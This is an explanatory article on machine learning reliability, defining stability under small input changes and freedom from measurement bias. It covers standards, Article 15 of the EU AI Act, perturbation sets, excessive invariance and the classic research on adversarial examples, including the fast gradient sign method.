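# Reliability of machine learning models: stability under small input changes and freedom from measurement bias

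## What it means to call a model reliable

In machine learning, developers fit a program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Hospitals use these models to sort medical images, banks to score loan applications, and email providers to filter spam. Reliability concerns whether people should rely on a model's output, but engineers, statisticians, psychologists and standards bodies define it differently. On one view, a model is reliable if its output barely changes when its input changes slightly, and if the measurements used for fitting, input and testing are free of systematic error.

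### Models, data and accuracy

A model is a function that developers have fitted to data. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or one patient's row in a table, and returns an output, which can be a class, a number or text. Many current models are neural networks, which are functions made of layers of simple arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers until the outputs match the examples in the data.

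Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain the usual set-up with a spam filter. Each example is a pair (X, Y), where X is the text and metadata of an email and Y is its recorded label, "spam" or "not spam". The developer draws N pairs at random from a source, modeled as a probability distribution P, and searches a family of candidate functions for an f that labels new emails correctly as often as possible. The accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new pair drawn from P. Developers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by the fraction of the emails they have that f labels correctly.

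It matters a good deal which emails they count. A flexible enough family of functions can match almost any set of labels, including labels that follow no pattern at all. A neural network trained on white noise, as Grote and colleagues point out, will fit its sample beautifully and then fail on the next one. Statisticians call this overfitting. They gauge the danger by the family's capacity, which is roughly how far the best-fitting function moves when the training data change a little. A straight line through a cloud of points hardly moves when one point does, while a fifth-degree polynomial may swing a long way. (Capacity concerns refitting a function to altered training data. Stability, the first of the two conditions, concerns a finished function and an altered input.)

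Developers therefore split their examples into training data, which they use to choose f, and test data, which they use to grade it and must not look at while still choosing. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the success rate on N test examples differs from the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nδ²). With 1,000 test emails and a δ of five percentage points, that chance is less than 1.4%. The drawback is that examples kept for testing can't be used for training. Strictly speaking, the test set also works only once, because a developer who sees the score, adjusts the model and tests again has begun to fit the model to the test data.

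All of this concerns new examples from P, but models are rarely used only on data from P. As the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value, so a model fitted to the first wave of patients would have learned patterns that no longer held later on. A model can also score well by using a shortcut. Grote and colleagues mention models that classify disease from annotations on the margins of medical images, which may be absent at another hospital. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, therefore consider good performance on data from the same source necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

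Even if the source of the data never changes, test accuracy can miss two other problems. First, accuracy is an average over random draws, whereas an attacker searches for the rare inputs, very close to ordinary ones, on which f errs. A random test sample may well contain none of these. Second, the equation f(X) = Y compares the output with the recorded label. If the labels in the training and test data err in the same direction, a model can score close to 100% by reproducing the error.

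### The parts of a measurement

Inputs and labels are mostly measurements of one sort or another: a camera's reading of reflected light, a laboratory's reading of a blood sample, a doctor's judgement of what a mole is. Any numerical measurement splits into three parts:

reading = true value + bias + random error

A kitchen scale might read 512, 509, 511 and 508 g in four weighings of a bag that holds exactly 500 g of flour. If the average over any longer run would also be 510 g, the scale has a bias of +10 g, and the random errors of the four readings are +2, −1, +1 and −2 g. Random error varies from one reading to the next, and averaging reduces it. If its typical size is 2 g and the readings are independent, the average of 100 readings has a typical random error of only 0.2 g, because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Averaging does not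 reduce the bias, which is still 10 g after a million weighings, so more data from the same scale only increase confidence in a wrong weight.

The cook cannot detect the bias from these readings alone, because she does not know the flour's true weight. The four readings look like those of a good scale weighing a 510 g bag. To find the bias, she needs a reference measurement, which is a more trustworthy measurement of the same quantity. She could use a certified 500 g weight or a better scale. Bias can also vary with the load. If a scale reads 2% high, its bias grows with the weight on it.

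Measurement bias, as used in the equation above, is a systematic gap between the recorded value and the true one. It can affect everyone equally or some groups more than others. "Bias" also has wider meanings in writing about AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides bias into systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive types, and links it closely to fairness. Ben Braiek and Khomh distinguish bias as systematic error from bias as discrimination.

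### The two conditions in one medical image

Consider a model that takes a photograph of a mole and returns "benign" or "malignant". Its developers trained it on thousands of photographs that doctors had labeled, and it did well on the test data.

The first condition is stability, meaning that the output stays the same, or within a stated tolerance, when the input changes slightly. Ben Braiek and Khomh cite work in which a model failed this condition when noise invisible to humans led it to label moles as malignant tumours. A small change of this kind is called a perturbation. An adversarial example is a photograph to which somebody has applied a slight perturbation, found by searching for one that makes the model err.

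Testing whether a model is stable when its input changes "slightly" requires a definition of that word. A tester can specify which changes are permitted, such as every change of at most 0.03 per pixel where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ben Braiek and Khomh's definition of a robust model also requires the tester to specify a domain of possible changes, along with a tolerance, which is the loss of performance acceptable for the model's intended use. They set that tolerance considerably lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. Unlike stability, which concerns the output at each input, their definition concerns performance over many inputs.

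The second condition is freedom from measurement bias. Suppose the clinic's camera makes every mole look darker than it is, and the model treats darkness as a sign of malignancy. The model then classifies a harmless mole as malignant, and may keep doing so under small changes to the photograph. No one can detect the fault from the model's behaviour on that photograph, just as no one can detect the 10 g from the four weighings.

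The labels can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the doctors judged the moles by eye and tended to call doubtful ones malignant. The fitted model will tend to do the same, and its errors will be scored as correct on a test set that the same doctors labeled. A biopsy, in which a laboratory examines the tissue, could serve as the reference measurement and reveal these errors. But even a model with a well-calibrated camera and biopsy labels for every mole may give a different output when a few pixels shift, so a model can meet either condition and fail the other. People disagree about whether measurement faults should count against a model's reliability at all.

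### How other fields use the word

Engineers call an item reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST takes this definition for AI systems from an international technical specification, along with two related terms. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values or to values accepted as true, and robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. NIST is revising the framework that contains these definitions.

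The engineering definition leaves the requirements and the conditions for somebody else to fill in. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point in its summary of experiments by a Stanford group, which chose five measures to fill the gap. For a model that recognises tumours, they would be:

- accuracy on images from the same sensor as in training;
- accuracy on images from other hospitals' sensors;
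- the ability to flag a type of tumour that was absent from the training data;
- honest confidence, so that of all images to which the model gives less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% contain one;
- resistance to deliberate tampering with the image.

The group evaluated more than 500 models on three image tasks (animal species, cancer and land use) and found that almost every change to the training method improved one measure and left the others roughly unchanged. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a loosely related task, which raised the group's combined score by more than 10% but slightly lowered same-sensor accuracy. CSET concludes that people should not treat reliability as a single, easily measured property. The evidence is broad for image classifiers but does not cover other kinds of models.

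The international standard ISO/IEC 25059, which sets out the properties that make up the quality of an AI system, treats robustness as part of reliability. A companion guide to evaluation (ISO, 2024) lists the other parts as maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), the standard's 2022 draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, with biased and adversarial inputs among the examples. Wang and colleagues also note that other ISO documents instead make reliability a part of robustness. The current edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is from 2023 (ISO, 2023), and ISO lists a draft second edition that will replace it.

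In psychology, reliability means consistency of scores. A questionnaire is reliable if the same people get much the same scores when they take it again, or when a different rater marks it. Psychologists use a separate term, validity, for whether it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. A constant bias, such as ten extra points on everyone's score, does not reduce reliability in this sense because it leaves people's ranking unchanged.

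Metrology, the science of measurement, works with a pair of terms instead. Precision is the closeness of repeated readings to one another, so a precise instrument has little random error. Trueness is the closeness of the average of very many readings to a reference value, so a true instrument has little bias. The kitchen scale is fairly precise and not very true. (Metrologists use "accuracy" for the closeness of a single reading to the true value, which takes in both kinds of error and is a different thing from a spam filter's success rate.)

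Statistical learning theory, which underlies the split into training and test data, treats a model as reliable if it is accurate on new data from the same source. Its central results bound the gap between the best-fitting function's accuracy on the training data and its accuracy on new data, given the number of examples and the capacity of the family of functions it was chosen from. Grote and colleagues observe that the theory provides no interesting guarantee of this kind for deep neural networks, whose families often have unbounded capacity. Developers of these networks therefore depend on the test data to estimate accuracy on new data.

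This two-part notion of reliability combines robustness, as defined in ISO/IEC 25059, with trueness, as defined in metrology. It narrows robustness to slight changes of the input and extends trueness from instruments to a model's inputs, labels and test scores. Stability is related to what psychologists call consistency, though they would treat freedom from measurement bias as part of validity. The notion sets no minimum accuracy, and it does not cover the breakdowns over time that engineers mean when they call a pump or a server unreliable.

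### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law has begun to make some of these terms legal requirements. The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas the law covers, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

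The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. For robustness, the systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err, and providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to them.

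Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify which changes a model must withstand. Instead, it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods with metrology authorities and others. It mentions bias only for systems that keep learning in use, because their biased outputs might be fed back to them as inputs. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training and test data.

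These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. The later date would normally apply to a mole classifier sold as a medical device. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

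The same regulation also lets the Commission limit Article 15's requirement for products where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Union's security law for digital products, a system that meets that law's conditions already counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, which covers adversarial examples. The regulation repeats this rule in the AI Act only to make it easier to see.

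## Stability under small input changes, defined exactly

To call a model stable, somebody first has to specify what must hold steady, what may change, which changes count and how much movement is acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, turn these four choices into a definition of robustness. The target is whatever should hold steady, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the largest movement of the target that still counts as steady. A target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

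distance between T and (T after setting M to m) ≤ tolerance

Nobody has to carry out all of these changes. It is enough that T would hold steady if somebody did.

The definition covers much more than stability. In one of Freiesleben and Grote's examples, the target is the accuracy of a model that detects COVID-19 in X-rays, and the modifier is the kind of X-ray device. For stability, the target is the model's output at one input, the modifier is that input, and the domain is the perturbation set.

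### The definition at a single input

Let f be a classifier, x an input, and S(x) all the altered versions of x that count as small changes. Then f is stable at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

A regression model returns a number, and exact equality would be too strict for it. If a surveyor remeasures a house and finds another tenth of a square metre, an estimate of its price may reasonably move a little. The definition for regression therefore includes a tolerance τ:

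|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every x′ in S(x).

With τ = $500, a move from $300,000 to $300,400 is acceptable and a move to $301,000 is not.

Many classifiers return a probability for each class, so a tester can require either the predicted class or the probabilities to stay stable. If a mole classifier's probability of "malignant" drops from 51% to 49%, the class changes although the probabilities have barely changed. If it drops from 99% to 52%, the class stays the same despite a much larger change in the probabilities. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) measures stability by adding up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities, then averaging over random perturbations. The sums for the two changes in the example are 0.04 and 0.94. A clinic that refers every mole classified as malignant needs a stable class, while a doctor who reads the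 percentage needs stable probabilities.

Freiesleben and Grote doubt that any one domain could suit every application, since some conditions always exist under which a given model performs badly.

### What counts as small

Testers usually fix the perturbation set with a distance and an upper limit. Three distances are common for images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1:

- the largest change per feature, where every pixel may move by up to the limit, independently of the others;
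- Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the number of pixels that change at all, by whatever amount.

These distances rank changes differently. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), shifting every pixel by 0.3 is a change of 0.3 by the first measure, 8.4 in Euclidean distance and 784 by the pixel count. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 by all three measures. A limit of 0.3 per pixel therefore allows the first change but not the second.

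In tabular data, the features also have different units, so a limit of 1 per feature would allow a change of one year in age and one dollar in income. The tester has to rescale the columns or set a limit for each, and should exclude changes that can't occur, such as a fractional change in the number of children.

Other perturbation sets are defined by changes that preserve an input's meaning. For images, the set might contain every rotation of up to five degrees, or every change in lighting that a clinic's lamps could produce. Such changes can greatly alter pixel values. Even a slight rotation moves sharp edges, and pixels along them may go from black to white. For text, the set might contain every version with at most two typing errors, or every rewording that people judge to have the same meaning.

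A model that is stable over one set of perturbations may not be stable over another. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a model that withstands a few word substitutions can still fail under paraphrases or changed characters, and a result for a small limit on the size of the changes may not hold for a larger one. Any claim of stability should therefore include the perturbation set.

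### The distance to the boundary

A small example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Take a model with two features, a and b, which computes the score

3a + 4b − 5

and returns "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. At the point (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the output is "yes". The output changes at the line where 3a + 4b = 5, which is the model's decision boundary.

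In Euclidean distance, the shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle. Along that path the score falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. It reaches zero at the point (1.4, 0.2), a distance of 1 away, so the stability radius is 1.

If each feature can instead move by up to t, the score falls most when both decrease by t, for a total drop of 3t + 4t = 7t. The score reaches zero at t = 5/7, or about 0.71, near the point (1.29, 0.29). The stability radius is now only 5/7, though the model and the input are the same. If only b can vary, the radius is 5/4.

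The same steps work for any linear score. The Euclidean radius is the score's absolute value divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the radius per feature is the same absolute value divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

Most models have curved boundaries, so dividing the margin by its fastest rate of change near the input gives a safe minimum for the radius, not its exact value. The margin is the gap between the scores of the two highest-scoring classes. *Margin and Consistency Supervision* derives a Euclidean radius from this ratio. For example, if the margin is 5 and can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, the radius is at least 0.5. Some certificates, which are proofs of stability, use this method, but it is hard to find a limit on the rate that isn't far too high.

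### Every change, or most changes

The definition so far is a worst-case one, so a model fails it if even one change in S(x) alters the output, however unlikely that change is. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) divides worst-case testing into three problems: whether any permitted change alters the output, how far the limit on changes can rise before one does, and which permitted change causes the largest error.

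The probabilistic alternative is to draw changes at random and find the share that alter the output. Zhao's formula gives the complement, the probability that the output stays the same:

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ within distance γ of x.

If each feature of the linear model's input at (2, 1) has an independent error, with every value from −0.8 to +0.8 equally likely, the model fails the worst-case test because 0.8 exceeds 5/7. But the errors that change "yes" to "no" fill only a triangle of area 0.015 in one corner of the square of possible errors, which has an area of 2.56. About 0.6% of random errors therefore change the output.

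Whether 0.6% is acceptable depends on where the changes come from. An attacker who knows the model will choose a change in the corner, so the rarity of such changes offers no protection. Zhao therefore links worst-case stability to security. For a sensor with ordinary noise, engineers usually need the failure rate to be acceptably low, not zero. Zhao considers the probabilistic version more useful for safety and reliability when there is no attacker.

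The probabilistic version has its own weakness, because its answer depends on the assumed distribution of changes. Suppose the two errors in the example come from one shared fault and are always equal. Each error is still uniformly distributed between −0.8 and +0.8, but the share of changes that alter the output rises from 0.6% to 5.4%. A tester who wrongly assumed independent errors would understate the failure rate by a factor of nine. The worst-case result is the same under either assumption.

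Testers sample small random changes to an input to estimate the share that alter the model's output. They can average this share over inputs drawn from actual use to estimate how often such changes will alter outputs overall, but the average can hide a few inputs at which the output flips half the time.

### Correctness, repeatability and retraining

To test whether a model is stable, we compare its outputs with one another rather than with the right answer. The mole classifier with the miscalibrated camera can therefore be stable and still wrong.

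Average accuracy can also hide instability, because two sets of answers can each be 50% correct without agreeing on any question. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) asked language models the same logical questions in several batches, with small changes in context and terminology, and treated the consistency of the answers as separate from their correctness.

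*perturber* (2026) reports a milder case of this on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. The experiment changed the wording of each question but not the answer choices. Edits involving easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but hardly changed its accuracy, because they turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Robust accuracy avoids this cancellation by counting an input only if the output is correct and stays correct under every change in the perturbation set.

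A model is repeatable if it gives the same output when it receives the same input twice. An image classifier normally does, but language models usually choose each word at random, according to probabilities the model computes, so one prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in 30%. Two runs of the identical prompt will disagree 42% of the time, so if the answer changes once after a typing error is added, that is poor evidence that the error caused the change. A tester can switch off the random choice, or run the prompt many times with and without the error and compare the shares of "yes".

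Algorithmic stability, a term from learning theory, concerns changes in the training data. If a stable training procedure fits one letter recogniser to 1,000 labeled images and another to 999 of them, the two will behave almost alike. The strict version, uniform stability, requires that removing any one training example change the loss (the penalty for an error) on any example by at most a number β. Theorists have known since 2002 that if β shrinks fast enough as the training set grows, the error on the training data is close to the error on new data from the same source.

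A procedure can have this property and still produce functions that are unstable under this definition, and the reverse can also happen. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same very jagged function has a β of zero, yet that function's output may change with the slightest change of input. Another procedure might find the most common label in the training data and return a function that gives that label for every input. This function is stable because it gives the same output for every input, but if 501 training labels are "benign" and 500 are "malignant", changing one "benign" label to "malignant" reverses the output for every patient.

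### Constant functions and unavoidable boundaries

That constant function is perfectly stable over any perturbation set, but useless. Freiesleben and Grote treat such cases as trivial because the modifier has no effect on the target. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a constant classifier to argue that researchers should track accuracy, excessive sensitivity (responding to changes that don't matter) and excessive invariance (failing to respond to changes that do).

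A classifier also cannot be perfectly stable unless it returns the same output for every input. Suppose a classifier returns "benign" for photograph A and "malignant" for photograph B. We can fade A into B by gradually moving every pixel from its value in A to its value in B, and every picture along the way is a possible input. The output must stop being "benign" at some point in the fade, and there are pictures arbitrarily close to that point with different outputs, so the classifier is unstable there however small the permitted change.

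The argument requires only two inputs with different outputs and an unbroken path between them. If such a path exists between any two inputs, the input space is called path-connected. Text has no continuous paths, but a similar argument works because a chain of single-character edits can turn any text into any other. If a model classifies the two texts differently, at least one edit in the chain changes the output.

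Testers cannot reasonably require a classifier to be stable at every possible input, because a small change can move an input near the boundary between two classes across it. They can require stability at the inputs that matter, which means the boundary must run where few of those inputs lie. Alternatively, the model can return "unsure" in a band between the classes. If the band is wider than the largest permitted change, no such change can turn "benign" directly into "malignant", though it can still turn either into "unsure". Regression models don't have this problem, because their output can move from 10 to 20 in steps that each stay within the tolerance.

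### Small changes that ought to alter the answer

The boundary also has to lie somewhere because the right answer changes between inputs. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) gives an example from tile-based computer games. Removing one key tile can make a solvable level impossible, so a classifier of solvable levels should change its output. The definition above would count it as unstable for doing so.

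Research on the opposite fault, in which the output stays the same when it should change, began in earnest with *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). The researchers built an image classifier that loses no information. It turns each picture into a list of numbers as long as the input, computes class probabilities from the first 1,000 and does not use the rest. Because the network also runs backwards, the researchers could combine the first 1,000 numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and recover an image. The result looked like the second picture, but the model gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network's 29.5% error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was close to that of standard networks of the time. A search on an ordinary network produced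 similar images.

These changes were large, which complicates the interpretation. If a model labels an image that looks like a dog "goose", it is too insensitive when the starting point is the photograph of the goose, but when the starting point is the photograph of the dog, the image is an ordinary adversarial example and the model is too sensitive. Jacobsen and colleagues pointed this out themselves.

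In another of their experiments, the researchers added a single pixel to each training image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in a place that gave away the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training data, but its error rate was 73.8% on test images without the pixel, although the digits were intact. The network had learned to use the pixel and had largely neglected the shape. The researchers attributed this to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. They added a penalty for information about the label in the unused numbers, which cut their reversible network's error on the same test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

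In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the usual perturbation limits that turn one MNIST digit into another for a human reader. Their program took a digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for slight rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand for each of two distances. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit.

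The program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits by changing a median of 25 pixels. It succeeded on 21 digits with a limit of 0.3 per pixel and on 37 with a limit of 0.4. The handmade changes at 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time. A limit of 0.4 is large enough to let a white stroke fade from 1 to 0.6 and the black background rise from 0 to 0.4, which leaves little of the original digit's contrast.

The researchers then tested a certified model, whose makers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move the output away from the recorded label. On the program's 100 altered digits at that limit, the output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched the label people gave 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but the perturbation set was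 wrong for the task because it contained changes that altered the right answer.

A very simple model can have the same fault. Jacobsen and colleagues described in 2019 a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. If a digit is purely black and white, changing each pixel by less than 0.5 doesn't affect the classifier's output. But two pictures that look like different digits to a person can become identical after rounding.

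Lowering the limit does not solve the problem, because no single limit suits every direction of change. Tramèr and colleagues show two alterations of a photograph of a goldfinch, each with a Euclidean size of 19. One adds noise that nobody would notice, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. A model can be stable under a limit below 19 and still fail on the noise, but to be stable under a limit above 19 it must output "goldfinch" for the pineapple.

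One could instead restrict S(x) to changes that preserve the right answer. The definition would then be sound but hard to apply, because somebody must already know the right answer for every altered input. Tramèr and colleagues prove a related result about distances aligned with the task, meaning that every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had one could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labeled example.

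They also found that training for stability made this fault worse. On digits that people had relabeled after changes to a few pixels, an undefended network matched the people's labels 80% of the time, while three models that other researchers had hardened against such changes matched them 38% to 58% of the time. Even training with limits below 0.1 per pixel increased the fault. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal it, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, and crude features that barely respond to changes, such as the number of bright pixels, predict some of them well. This evidence shows that the trade-off exists, but it comes from a few hundred altered images of an unusually simple kind, so it is little guide to the trade-off's size elsewhere.

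Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* that some of the conflict is avoidable. They trained MNIST networks on adversarial examples, which should leave the output unchanged, and on digits altered so that the output should change. Tramèr and colleagues' program had mislabeled many of these altered digits, so ten people relabeled 500 of them. The table gives the accuracy of three networks on unaltered digits and on 100 test images of each kind of alteration.

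| Training | Unaltered digits | Changes that keep the digit | Changes that alter the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds together recovered more than half of the lost ability to respond to real changes, but lowered resistance to adversarial examples by about ten points. Training on one kind after the other worked less well.

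Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* that networks can be insensitive to large changes in a photograph even if they are not reversible. Their program moves one photograph step by step towards another, avoiding changes that would lower the model's confidence. It turned a goose into what people would recognise as a Scottish terrier, while a standard network kept returning "goose" with very high confidence. Networks trained on adversarial examples had the same fault, for changes well beyond the size limits used in their training.

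Language models can also miss a small change that matters. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave programming tasks to six leading models and flipped one quantifier, a word such as "all" or "some", which changed the task. Only 54% of the resulting programs reflected the change. When the researchers deleted 90% of the prompt, the programs still passed the original tests in 85% of cases, which suggests that the models were often reproducing familiar solutions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that stronger models handled rewordings that kept the meaning well, but every model did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, computing an answer where it should have flagged the impossibility.

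## Why neural networks are fragile to adversarial changes

In 2013, researchers found that a neural network's decision boundary lies extremely close to almost every ordinary input, including inputs that the network classifies correctly. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption that few people had questioned: if a network recognises a photograph, it will also recognise any photograph that looks the same to a person. They took a photograph x and a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network f return that class:

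minimise the Euclidean size of r, subject to f(x + r) = the wrong class, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Finding the smallest change that makes a neural network choose a particular wrong class is hard to do exactly. The researchers approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for that class, varying the weight until they found a small change that worked.

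"Intriguing properties of neural networks" found small changes that caused misclassification for every image and every network it tested. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of ImageNet photographs, labeled a set of altered pictures "ostrich" though they plainly showed other things. The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

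A small network for MNIST digits had an error rate of 1.64% on the test set. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

Many adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one used to find them. Changes computed for a network with 200 units per layer fooled a network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, and some examples fooled networks trained on different images. The examples were therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues nevertheless pictured them as "pockets" in the space of images that random sampling would almost never hit.

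### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that even a plain linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough features. Other researchers had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues also disputed the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets of the input space.

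Take a linear model with 10,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. It gives some input a score of 1.0, and any positive score means "yes". An attacker may change each feature by at most 0.03. Lowering a feature that has a positive weight reduces the score by 0.0003, and so does raising a feature that has a negative weight. One such change hardly matters, but if the attacker makes all 10,000, the score falls by

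10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.0

and ends at −2.0, a clear "no". With n features, an average absolute weight of m and a limit of ε per feature, the worst change moves the score by nmε. More features give the attacker a larger total effect, although no single feature moves any further than before.

Now suppose that chance decides the direction of each change. About half the changes raise the score, the other half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The sum of n independent contributions grows only with the square root of n, so the score typically moves by

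√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03,

a hundredth of the worst case. Even random changes of 0.3 per feature, ten times the attacker's limit, typically move the score by only 0.3, and they turn "yes" into "no" about 0.04% of the time. The attacker needs barely more than 0.01 per feature. A model can therefore withstand a great deal of random noise and still have an adversarial example very close by.

### The one-step gradient attack

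Many neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. Developers build them from units that respond linearly or almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore also work against a neural network.

The attack starts from the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises when that pixel becomes brighter. A computer obtains the whole list in one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that it uses in training. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full limit in whichever direction raises the loss:

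x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Researchers call this the fast gradient sign method. It finds the exact worst-case change for a linear model with two classes. For a neural network, it gives an approximation that takes little compute, and later attacks improve on it by taking many smaller steps.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the approximation to make several models misclassify images of handwritten digits. A linear model's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. With the same limit, a deep network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read such digits easily. An ensemble of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, had an error rate of 91.1%.

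The researchers also tracked the network's class scores as they moved an image further along the attack direction. The scores changed nearly linearly, and the wrong class persisted over a wide range of distances. This suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than small pockets, so an attacker mainly has to find the right direction.

Linearity might also explain why attacks carry over between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, an attack on one should push the others towards the same mistake. On images that fooled both the deep network and a linear classifier, the two agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. One RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an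 average confidence of 1.2%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions that could resist the attack were hard to train.

### Why random testing misses the danger

The arithmetic of the linear example has a general form, which Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at Euclidean distance ε. A tester draws a change at random from all changes of size at most δ, where δ is larger than ε. The probability that this change crosses the boundary is at most

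½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of features. Since the bracket is less than 1 and the exponent grows with n, the probability shrinks exponentially as features are added. For a small colour image with 3,072 features and random changes ten times the distance to the boundary, it is about one in ten million.

This result says nothing about how many inputs lie near the boundary. For that, Sutton and colleagues analysed a simple model of the data. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the two balls overlap, and the classifier cuts halfway between their centres. Let the centres be only 0.1 apart. In three dimensions such a classifier would hardly beat guessing. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the flat plane through its centre, so almost all the points of each class sit in a thin layer about 0.05 from the boundary. If the points are spread evenly through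 each ball, the theorems give three figures:

- the classifier errs on fewer than 2 inputs in a million;
- for all but 2 inputs in a million, some change of size 0.1 produces a wrong output;
- a random change of up to that size produces a wrong output at most about 3 times in 100,000.

A classifier can thus be almost perfectly accurate and appear stable under noise, yet be fragile to adversarial changes on almost every input. The proof requires that the data not be too dense anywhere in the balls, and that the limit on the Euclidean size of the changes stay fixed as the number of features, n, grows. A fixed limit per pixel doesn't meet the second requirement, because it allows the Euclidean size of the changes to grow with the square root of n. The theorems also extend to other data distributions and to boundaries with a limited slope.

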